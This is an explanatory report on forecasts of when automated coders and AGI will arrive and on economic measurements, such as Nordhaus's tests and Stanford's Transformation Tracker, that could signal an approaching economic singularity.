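The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an *automated coder* will arrive. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November, Kokotajlo said that the intelligence explosion itself would apparently happen in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI's target date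 for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

Other forecasts concern what many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match or beat people across most kinds of work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) reports that, as of January, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected "strong AGI" in 2033. By late July, they expected it in October 2032. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results of the research group AI Impacts' newest survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the views of a panel of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

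| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | None stated | 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | A company target, not a probability | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | An automated coder | Since August, that progress is as fast as technically feasible | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) in April 2026, slightly earlier in August |
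| Metaculus users | The first general AI system | None stated | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation can be automated | The same | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

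None of these is a date for an economic singularity. An AI company could have an automated coder while the world economy was still growing by 3% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as people doing the same job. Few firms would replace their staff at that price, so AGI by this definition could exist for years before it was cheap enough to affect growth.

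The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gives an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the median date is later, probably in the late 2050s. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance under the assumption reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), and the experts expect the latter to rise from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065.

Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. The news outlet Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 22% thought AGI already existed and 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

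Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI could improve itself recursively but disagreed about when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two. Superforecasters gave a median chance of 8%.

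### How forecasters arrive at a date

The AI Futures Project extrapolates trends. Its preferred measure is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group takes uplift minus 1 and assumes, in its simplest model, that this quantity doubles at a constant rate. If uplift is U₀ now and U₁ when an automated coder arrives, and each doubling takes D months, the wait in months is

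D × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The forecast date is sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo thinks the lowest plausible value for present uplift is about 1.04, and starting from that value would delay the date to spring 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. But the employees were estimating their own speed-up, which the AI Futures Project thinks they probably overestimate.

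The group also extrapolates METR's time horizon and the revenue of the leading AI company. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The same people chose the parameters for all three methods, which weakens this agreement as evidence. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. For the time horizon, they aren't sure that any finite length of task corresponds to an automated coder.

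Each forecaster then adjusts the model's output using their own judgement. Brendan Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Since August, the group has also assumed in its forecasts that only technical difficulty slows progress. If governments or companies hold AI back, the real date will be later than the forecast.

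Survey forecasts rely on judgement, and the wording of a question can affect them more than anything the respondents know. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task and when they would be able to do every job, and the median answers were 56 years apart. The organisers aren't sure why, since a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that respondents typically gave three pairs of a year and a probability, so an analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps also involve judgement.

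Survey results also depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts invited researchers at nearly 20,000 email addresses and analysed 1,580 responses, but its survey may include too few such researchers. Its organisers think staff at the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less. The answers date from December 2024, although the results appeared only in September 2026.

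Growth models require a guess about technology as well as a theory of the economy. Epoch AI's GATE simulates the loop in which automation raises output and output funds more computing power. It gives a growth rate for every year, but only after someone assumes how much computing power it would take to automate all tasks. Roodman's date of 2047 does not depend on that assumption because it comes from a curve fitted to past output.

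### What forecasters expect of growth

The most detailed forecasts of growth come from a survey of American prospects that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for forecasts of GDP growth both overall and in three scenarios for AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. Research that once took years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. This is close to the condition under which the theory predicts explosive growth.

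The table gives median forecasts of average annual growth. The ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile.

| Group | 2025–29, all scenarios | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49, all scenarios | 2045–49, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists (64) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| AI experts (47) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) |
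| Superforecasters (35) | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| General public (261) | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5% to 7.1%) |

Even the AI experts' 90th percentile for growth, 9.3%, is less than half of Nordhaus's 20% threshold, though some individual experts forecast growth well above 10%. The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance but didn't expect an economic singularity even in that scenario.

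Their most common reason was that earlier technologies, such as electricity, cars and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the survey, reports that some doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

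The rapid scenario describes what AI can do, not how widely firms use it. AI that capable might speed up its own adoption, but the organisers told respondents that regulation, social norms and integration problems could delay it. An economist could therefore accept every step in the argument for a singularity and still forecast 3.5%.

The respondents were also a small, self-selected group. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours. Weighting the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and region changed the results very little.

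Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve. They contrast this with the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people mostly disagree about capabilities. If their result is right, a reliable date for AGI would leave most of the dispute about growth unresolved.

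Most official projections are lower still. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% for 2025 to 2029 with nine other forecasts. Eight of them, including those of the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the US Congressional Budget Office, were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, was 2.8%. For the late 2040s, the two available projections were 1.3% and 1.6%.

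Economic models give a much wider range than surveys do. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. An OECD study puts the gain in labour productivity at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year over a decade in the countries most exposed to AI. At the other extreme, Anton Korinek's model of an economy with AGI allows productivity growth of more than 18% a year. Acemoglu's and Korinek's results can both be correct, because Acemoglu counts only the tasks he thinks firms will realistically automate in the near future, whereas Korinek assumes machines that can do almost all work.

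A few people in the technology industry have made much bolder forecasts. In a January 2026 article, the Foundation for American Innovation quoted Elon Musk as saying that double-digit growth would arrive within 12 to 18 months and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years. The first prediction should therefore come true or fail by mid-2027. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon forecast US growth of more than 5% in 2027, which would be fast but not unprecedented.

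### How far the forecasts have moved

Since 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates have moved later and then earlier again. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. Lifland told the podcast AXRP that this timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the project began writing the scenario (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was late 2029. Three months later it was mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

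Lifland's dates followed a similar path. In 2025 he expected a slightly more capable coding system in 2030. He later forecast the automated coder for early 2032. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he moved that forecast to mid-2030, a shift of about a year and a half in a single quarter.

In August the group compared the events of *AI 2027* with what had happened and judged that real progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But the group also changed its model to include the time needed to train each new system, which made very fast progress after the automated coder less likely.

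The November shift followed a report by METR, which had placed four researchers at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Mother Jones reports that both a sceptic and a METR researcher wanted more data.

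The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal progress. If he is right, forecasts can jump more because a report got people's attention than because AI suddenly changed.

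In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task has moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over those eight years. The latest date is close to what experts expected before the present boom. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that gave a median of 2040 to 2050, though it had different respondents and used a different definition.

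Most forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel changed their views little between 2025 and spring 2026. The institute asked them both times how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

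### Have past forecasts been too early or too late?

Older predictions give good reason for scepticism. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed. AI Impacts' latest median, 18 years after the survey, fits this pattern. However, the wait in these surveys has shrunk by more than half, which would not happen if forecasters always placed human-level AI twenty years away.

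Kurzweil's economic predictions have done badly. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) contains no growth forecast of his own, but in an essay from January 2001 he argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation found that growth from 2002 to 2024 exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil also predicted that recessions would be short and shallow, but the recession that began about seven years later was the deepest since the 1930s.

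In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Ray Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed. He argues that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. A smartphone adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP, although it is far more powerful than a computer that cost $3.1 million in 1963, and he estimates that Facebook gave Americans $287 billion of value in 2020, mostly free of charge. People do get benefits that GDP doesn't count, but if future AI also delivers its benefits mostly outside GDP, there may be no economic singularity to observe, however good the technology becomes.

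Well-known predictions about AI itself have often been too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks the "loudest" public claims, had graded five by September 2026. Only the prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The failures included Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would write 90% of code by then. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. Amodei's was also much less wrong than Musk's, as the share of code written by AI at Anthropic passed 80% in May 2026.

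Cautious forecasters have also been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18. Todd's own March 2025 forecasts were also too slow, although critics had accused him of believing company hype.

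AI progress also nearly overtook a forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel while its survey was still open. In April 2026, METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that the best AI system completed four times out of five, was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, so nearly all the growth the experts had expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

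Some of this apparent underestimation could come from the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete there grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. Tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and most work can't be marked that way. A forecaster who underestimates test scores can therefore still be right about AI's performance at work.

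The recent forecasts that proved too cautious were all about what AI can do, mostly in tests. Their errors are a good reason to take early dates for an automated coder seriously. Forecasts of economic growth have not yet proved too cautious in the same way. The American economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025, and forecasters who expected AI to push growth far above its usual range have so far been wrong.

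## Which economic measurements would show an approach?

If an economic singularity were approaching, several measurements should change before growth reached 20% a year. Nordhaus derived six tests from his model, in which machines gradually take over production from workers, and applied them to American data.

| Measurement | Sign of an approach | Result in the 2017 draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous |
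| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative |
| Capital share | Rising | Weakly positive |
| Capital-output ratio | Rising faster and faster | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising | Weakly positive |
| Productivity growth outside information technology (a check for mismeasurement) | Rising | Negative |

The 2021 version has the same six tests, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026). The 2021 introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), again concludes that the singularity is not near, but calls this conclusion "tentative". The figures below come from the 2017 draft.

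### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters most, because in Nordhaus's model growth can accelerate without limit only if this elasticity is above 1. Economists estimate it from how capital's income changes relative to labour's when firms use more machines per worker. If machines per worker rise by 10% and capital's relative income rises by about 2%, the elasticity is 1.25. If capital's relative income falls, the elasticity is below 1.

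Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Nordhaus cites a 1976 study by Ernst Berndt that found about 1.2, a 2008 survey in which Robert Chirinko favoured values below 1, and two studies from 2014 that found about 1.25 worldwide and 0.7 in American manufacturing.

The question is hard to settle because his own estimates depend on what he assumed about technology. For American business between 1948 and 2014, he found an elasticity of 1.08 when he assumed that new technology favoured neither machines nor workers. When he allowed for a steady bias in technology, the estimate fell to 0.66. If capital's share rises as firms buy more machines, machines may be replacing workers easily, or new technology may be raising capital's share even though machines replace workers poorly. Income data alone can't separate these explanations.

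Trade can also make the elasticity look higher than it is. If firms move their most labour-intensive factories abroad, the remaining factories have more machines per worker and pay a smaller share of their income in wages, even though no machine has replaced a worker.

An elasticity of substitution below 1 would not rule out a singularity either. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines and workers are complements at any given moment, but firms accumulate data that make machines more productive. Machines eventually become good enough to substitute for workers, and output goes to infinity at a finite date.

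### Productivity growth

Rising productivity growth is the most direct sign of an approach, since the theory predicts it. Nordhaus calls this test "decidedly negative" because American total factor productivity growth had slowed since the 1950s. He also warns that many things can raise productivity growth, so a positive result would provide little evidence about the cause.

The recent figures don't change his result much. In its update of 1 July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that neither TFP growth nor growth in output per hour worked had broken from recent levels. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that American productivity gains have been surprising, but that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks they predate AI. The two reports are compatible, since gains can surprise forecasters and still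 lie within the range of past fluctuations.

Ordinary business conditions can raise measured productivity. When demand is strong, firms run their existing machines for longer, and the extra output counts as TFP growth. When firms dismiss their least productive workers in a recession, output per hour rises although no individual worker has become more productive.

### Capital share

Nordhaus measured capital's share as all income other than pay for labour. In the whole American economy, this share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000.

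Capital's share of income has continued its long-term rise. Mint's *The big money in today’s economy is going to capital, not labour* reports that workers received 58% of American income in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025. Labour's share was at a record low by September 2026, according to Roytburg.

Most of this decline happened before AI could have caused it. Mint lists weaker trade unions and outsourcing as causes, both of which reduced workers' bargaining power in the 1980s and 1990s. Businesses also began to spend more on computers and software, which they must replace every few years. The cost of replacing them counts as non-labour income, so capital's share can rise without making the owners of capital richer. Housing and measurement problems may also explain part of the rise in capital's share, which is why Nordhaus treats his figures as an upper limit.

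Automation can explain about half the fall in labour's share of income between 1987 and 2016, according to a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo that Mint cites. But this was automation by industrial robots and ordinary computers, and it didn't speed up growth.

Wages could help distinguish these explanations. They should grow slowly if weak bargaining power is reducing labour's share, but accelerate if the economy is approaching Nordhaus's singularity. In his model with an elasticity of 1.25, wages grow four-fifths as fast as output when the number of workers is constant, so they would rise by 16% a year once output was growing by 20%.

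The online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists accelerating wages among Nordhaus's tests, in place of one of the six above. According to an appendix to the 2017 draft, real wages in private business grew by 2.3% a year between 1960 and 1990, 2.6% in the 1990s and 1.5% between 2000 and 2013. Capital's share was therefore rising fastest while wage growth was slowing, which fits weak bargaining power better than an approaching singularity.

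Average wages could be misleading if AI replaced only some kinds of workers. Nordhaus describes a case in which machines can do everything unskilled workers do, so unskilled wages fall with the price of machines while skilled wages rise sharply. He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once. Their skill lost its value when adding machines arrived.

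### Capital-output ratio

The capital-output ratio is an economy's capital divided by its annual output. Nordhaus expects it to rise at an accelerating rate before a singularity, because the stock of machines grows faster than output. In US data, the ratio fell 0.5% a year between 1960 and 1990, 1.2% a year in the 1990s, and 0.2% a year between 2000 and 2012.

Information capital grew faster than output, but by a shrinking margin. The stock of software outgrew output by 18.2% a year between 1960 and 1990, 10.2% in the 1990s and 3.2% between 2000 and 2012. Information capital was also too small a share of all capital to raise the overall ratio of capital to output.

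The Stanford Digital Economy Lab leaves this test out because the ratio of capital to output could rise or fall. It might rise at first, if some kinds of capital multiplied before automation raised output much, and would then fall as each machine produced more and more output.

The disagreement depends partly on whether one adjusts the number of machines for quality. Suppose capital receives 80% of income, the number of workers is constant, the number of machines grows by 15% a year and their quality improves by 10% a year. Quality-adjusted machine input then grows by about 25% a year, and output grows by 80% of that, or 20%. Relative to output, the number of machines falls by about 5% a year, while quality-adjusted input rises by about 5% a year.

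Nordhaus is right to expect the ratio of capital to output to rise at this stage, because he uses quality-adjusted figures. But the rise can't keep accelerating, because as capital's share approaches 100%, output grows almost as fast as machine input and even the quality-adjusted ratio levels off. Official statistics may also miss part of the improvement in machines, which would put the measured ratio between the adjusted and unadjusted ones. Stanford's decision to drop the test therefore seems sensible.

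A recession can produce a positive result as well. Output falls while the factories and computers are still there, so the ratio rises.

### Information capital

If machines that process information are taking over the economy, their share of all capital should be growing. Information-processing equipment rose from 1.8% of private fixed assets in 1960 to 4.5% in 1990, then fell to 3.7% in 2012. Intellectual property, which includes software and research, rose from 2.8% to 4.6% and then to 6.4% in the same years. Together they made up about 10% of private capital in 2012, which was more than in 1960 but still a small share.

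Computers' share of capital fell from 0.7% in 1990 to 0.5% in 2012, even though firms were buying much more computing power. Its price was falling so quickly that the value of firms' computers didn't keep up with the value of their other capital.

The growth of intellectual property also had causes unrelated to machines replacing workers. In 2012, firms' research and development capital was worth more than twice as much as their software. A drug company that spends more on clinical trials therefore raises the share of "information capital" in this test.

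### Mismeasurement

Productivity might be accelerating without the statistics showing it. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that nobody had a good way to measure the benefits of Silicon Valley's products. Nordhaus considers the iPhone 6 camera, which cost about $20 to make and took pictures as good as those from a $100 to $200 compact camera. People were also taking about twenty times as many photographs as before. He estimates the uncounted benefit at roughly $25 billion a year, which is large compared with spending on phones but only a little over 0.1% of American GDP.

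He argues that most unrecorded improvements in information technology would show up in other statistics. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002. If an airline's computers improve by more than the statistics record, the airline can carry more passengers with the same recorded inputs, and its measured productivity rises. Only improvements in the technology consumers buy can stay hidden, and those purchases were about 2.5% of GDP.

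The draft then contains an arithmetic error. Nordhaus supposes that official figures understate productivity growth in these consumer products by 10 percentage points a year, and says that national productivity growth would then be 0.025 points too low. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25%, ten times as much. The corrected figure is a quarter of the 1% annual TFP growth he reports for 2000 to 2014, so the understatement would be too large to ignore but far too small to hide a singularity.

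Nordhaus also looked for hidden improvements in industries that use information technology. Between 1987 and 2014, TFP grew by 7.6% a year in computer and electronics manufacturing and by 2.7% in air transport, the next fastest industry. Growth was slower after 2000 than before in 20 of the 34 industries he lists, so there was no general acceleration. One of the exceptions was oil and gas extraction, where TFP growth rose from −1.6% to 3.5% a year. Fracking transformed the industry during this period, which shows that productivity can accelerate in an industry outside information technology for reasons specific to that industry.

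AI has revived the worry about measurement. *Now you see it, now you don’t* (Khanna, 2026) reports Nobel laureate Michael Spence's view that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely appear in the statistics. This could well be true of free or improved services, but it is much harder to believe of growth at 20% a year. If true growth were 20% and measured growth 2%, after ten years the economy would be about five times as large as the official figures showed, and people would notice that many extra goods and services even if the statistics missed them.

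### A century away?

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income, so he extended the trends in the two positive tests to see when they would reach 80%. At 0.47 percentage points a year, the capital share of income would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years depending on which years the trend covers. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. Equipment and intellectual property together would reach 80% around 2149 if their share of capital kept growing at its 1960–2012 pace.

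These dates depend heavily on the period used to measure the trend. By Mint's figures, the non-labour share of income rose from 42% to 48.6% in 45 years, or about 0.15 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2240, compared with the early 2090s at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year.

A more basic problem is that a straight line drawn through an accelerating process gives too late a date. In the hyperbolic economy described earlier, growth rises from 2.5% to 3.3% over the first ten years. A straight line through those two figures reaches 20% in year 210, but growth gets there in year 35. A new line drawn in year 30, using growth in years 20 and 30, reaches 20% in year 50, still 15 years late.

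The capital share can't exceed 100%, so if machine input grows at a constant rate, the share follows an S-curve that slows down after 50%. The table shows how long capital would take to go from 40% of income to 80% in Nordhaus's model, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a constant number of workers. For this, the ratio of capital's income to labour's has to rise sixfold, and it grows by about 0.2% for every 1% of growth in machine input.

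| Annual growth of machine input | Initial rise in capital share | Straight line reaches 80% | Model reaches 80% | Output growth at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5 points a year | 83 years | 90 years | 8% |
| 25% | 1.2 points a year | 33 years | 36 years | 20% |
| 50% | 2.4 points a year | 17 years | 18 years | 40% |

If machine input grows by 10% a year, the capital share initially rises at almost exactly the pace Nordhaus measured. If that growth rate stayed constant, his straight-line projection would give a date slightly too early. In his full model, however, machine input grows faster and faster because rising output allows more investment in machines. If its growth rate rose from 10% to 25% a year, the capital share would reach 80% much sooner than the straight line predicts.

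The last column shows that a capital share of 80% is not a reliable marker. If machine input were still growing by only 10% a year at that point, output would be growing by 8%, well short of Nordhaus's threshold.

Nordhaus's estimate of a century therefore assumes that slow trends stay slow. People who expect a singularity think AI will end those trends, so extending the trends can't refute their view. His conclusion also depends on his choice of model. Overcoming Bias praises the tests but notes that his is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity. If AI took over research but not production, for example, productivity growth could accelerate while the capital share barely changed, because researchers earn only a small part of national income.

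### Stanford's tracker

Nordhaus hoped that his tests would provide a running scoreboard. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes one, the Transformation Tracker, and updates it monthly. Its 12 indicators for the United States include three of Nordhaus's measurements (productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital), some in several versions. The lab left out the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret, and unmeasured productivity because no regular figures exist. It added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and a measure of how much capital contributes along whole supply chains.

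The *network-adjusted private capital share* is the fraction of spending on a product that goes to capital, counting both the firm that sells it and every supplier further up the chain. Suppose a computer maker buys $60 of parts for every $100 of sales. If it pays $20 of the remaining $40 to capital, and capital across its supply chain receives $15 of the $60 spent on parts, the share is 35%. At 100%, machines would be making machines with no human labour anywhere in the chain, which is the closed loop that the argument for a singularity depends on.

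The lab decides how unusual each recent reading is by simulating alternative histories:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the indicator, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far the data stray from the trend and how long such deviations last.
2. It generates many artificial histories with the same properties and fits the trend again to each of them, to allow for errors in the original estimate.
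3. From each of these it simulates values for the years after 2019, on the assumption that the trend stopped rising or falling in 2010.
4. It compares the average of the actual data over a year with the simulated values.

A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and one between the 20th and 80th is neutral.

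The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's edition of 1 July 2026 has two strong readings, four mild, six neutral and none contradictory. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". In the June edition, when the page was still called the Takeoff Tracker, the real interest rate was neutral and the other 11 readings were the same.

Six readings above the 80th percentile is more than chance would normally produce. If nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a one-in-five chance of scoring that high, so two or three of the 12 should. If the indicators were independent, the chance of six or more would be only about 2%. But they aren't independent, since three of the six measure information capital in different ways.

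The assumption that the share stays flat after 2010 matters even more. Suppose a share has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997 and typically strays from its trend by about one point. If it keeps rising at that pace, then in about 2016, years before modern AI, it passes the 95th percentile of simulations that hold it flat after 2010. The lab chose this method deliberately because it counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence too. That is defensible, since Nordhaus's model also predicts a long, slow rise in capital's share, but it means that a strong reading doesn't show that anything has accelerated.

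The two strong readings are the capital share and the share of software and research in firms' capital. The lab describes both as continuing their historical upward trends, without a break.

The supply-chain measure shows that capital's share is flat or falling slightly in electronics, where one might expect the loop to close first. The highest share in any industry is also flat, and below its peak from earlier this century. So as of July, machines were not replacing human labour in making other machines on any scale these figures could detect.

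*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) discusses an essay in which Philip Trammell of the Stanford team and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that labour's share of income will go to zero in the long run. Yet Trammell wrote in the tracker's June edition that the economic data still showed little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Most of these indicators can change only after the economy has started to change. Interest rates could move earlier, because they depend partly on what people expect. If you expect to be much richer in ten years, you have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer you more interest. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish formalised this argument, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites their 2025 paper as a reason for tracking interest rates.

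The standard formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

r = ρ + θg

In this formula, r is the real interest rate, not the feedback exponent it stands for elsewhere. The expected growth rate of consumption is g, people's impatience is ρ, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, the real rate is 3% when people expect growth of 2%, and 21% when they expect growth of 20%.

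Now suppose people are certain that growth will be 2% for five years and 20% for the five years after that. Growth would average 11%, so the real rate on a ten-year loan would be 12%, and no lender would accept 3%. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a singularity within ten years.

They are much weaker evidence that investors give it no chance. If people think the same acceleration has only a 10% chance, the formula gives a ten-year rate of about 3.6%, just 0.6 percentage points higher than if they expected no acceleration. Real interest rates often move by more than that for other reasons.

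Public debt is one of those reasons, because a government that borrows more has to attract more savings and may have to pay higher interest to get them. Central banks also influence long-term rates. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centres can raise rates too, whether or not the data centres pay for themselves. Fear of AI could also raise rates, since people who expect a catastrophe would have little reason to save.

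The tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. Its reading moved from neutral in June to mild in July, though in both months the lab described rates as elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution". A one-step change near a cut-off is weak evidence of a meaningful shift.

Whatever people expect about growth, rates should also rise because firms can afford to pay more to borrow money for an extra machine if it produces more output. Nordhaus disagrees in a passing remark in his draft, where he writes that real interest rates fall to zero as growth accelerates, and compares this to an outcome John Maynard Keynes imagined. This is hard to reconcile with his own model. In the accelerating case, each unit of capital produces more and more output and almost all of that output goes to capital, so the return on capital should rise. Stanford's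 position therefore seems better.

### What else could explain the readings?

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cautions that its indicators are consistent with an AI-driven explosion in growth but do not prove one. For each indicator, the table lists something other than AI that could raise it.

| Indicator | Reading, 1 July 2026 | Another possible cause of a rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output growth | Neutral | Recovery from a recession, as in 2021 |
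| TFP growth | Neutral | Strong demand, which makes firms run their machines for longer |
| Output per hour of work | Neutral | Dismissal of the least productive workers |
| Real interest rate | Mild | More government borrowing |
| Capital share | Strong | Weaker unions, outsourcing, or equipment that wears out sooner |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral | Higher profit margins for chip companies |
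| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral | High oil prices, which raise profits in an industry with few workers |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | A slump in purchases of other equipment, such as aircraft |
| Software as a share of software and research | Mild | Cuts in research spending |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Less construction of offices and factories |
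| Growth in energy use | Neutral | A cold winter |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Electric cars and air conditioning |

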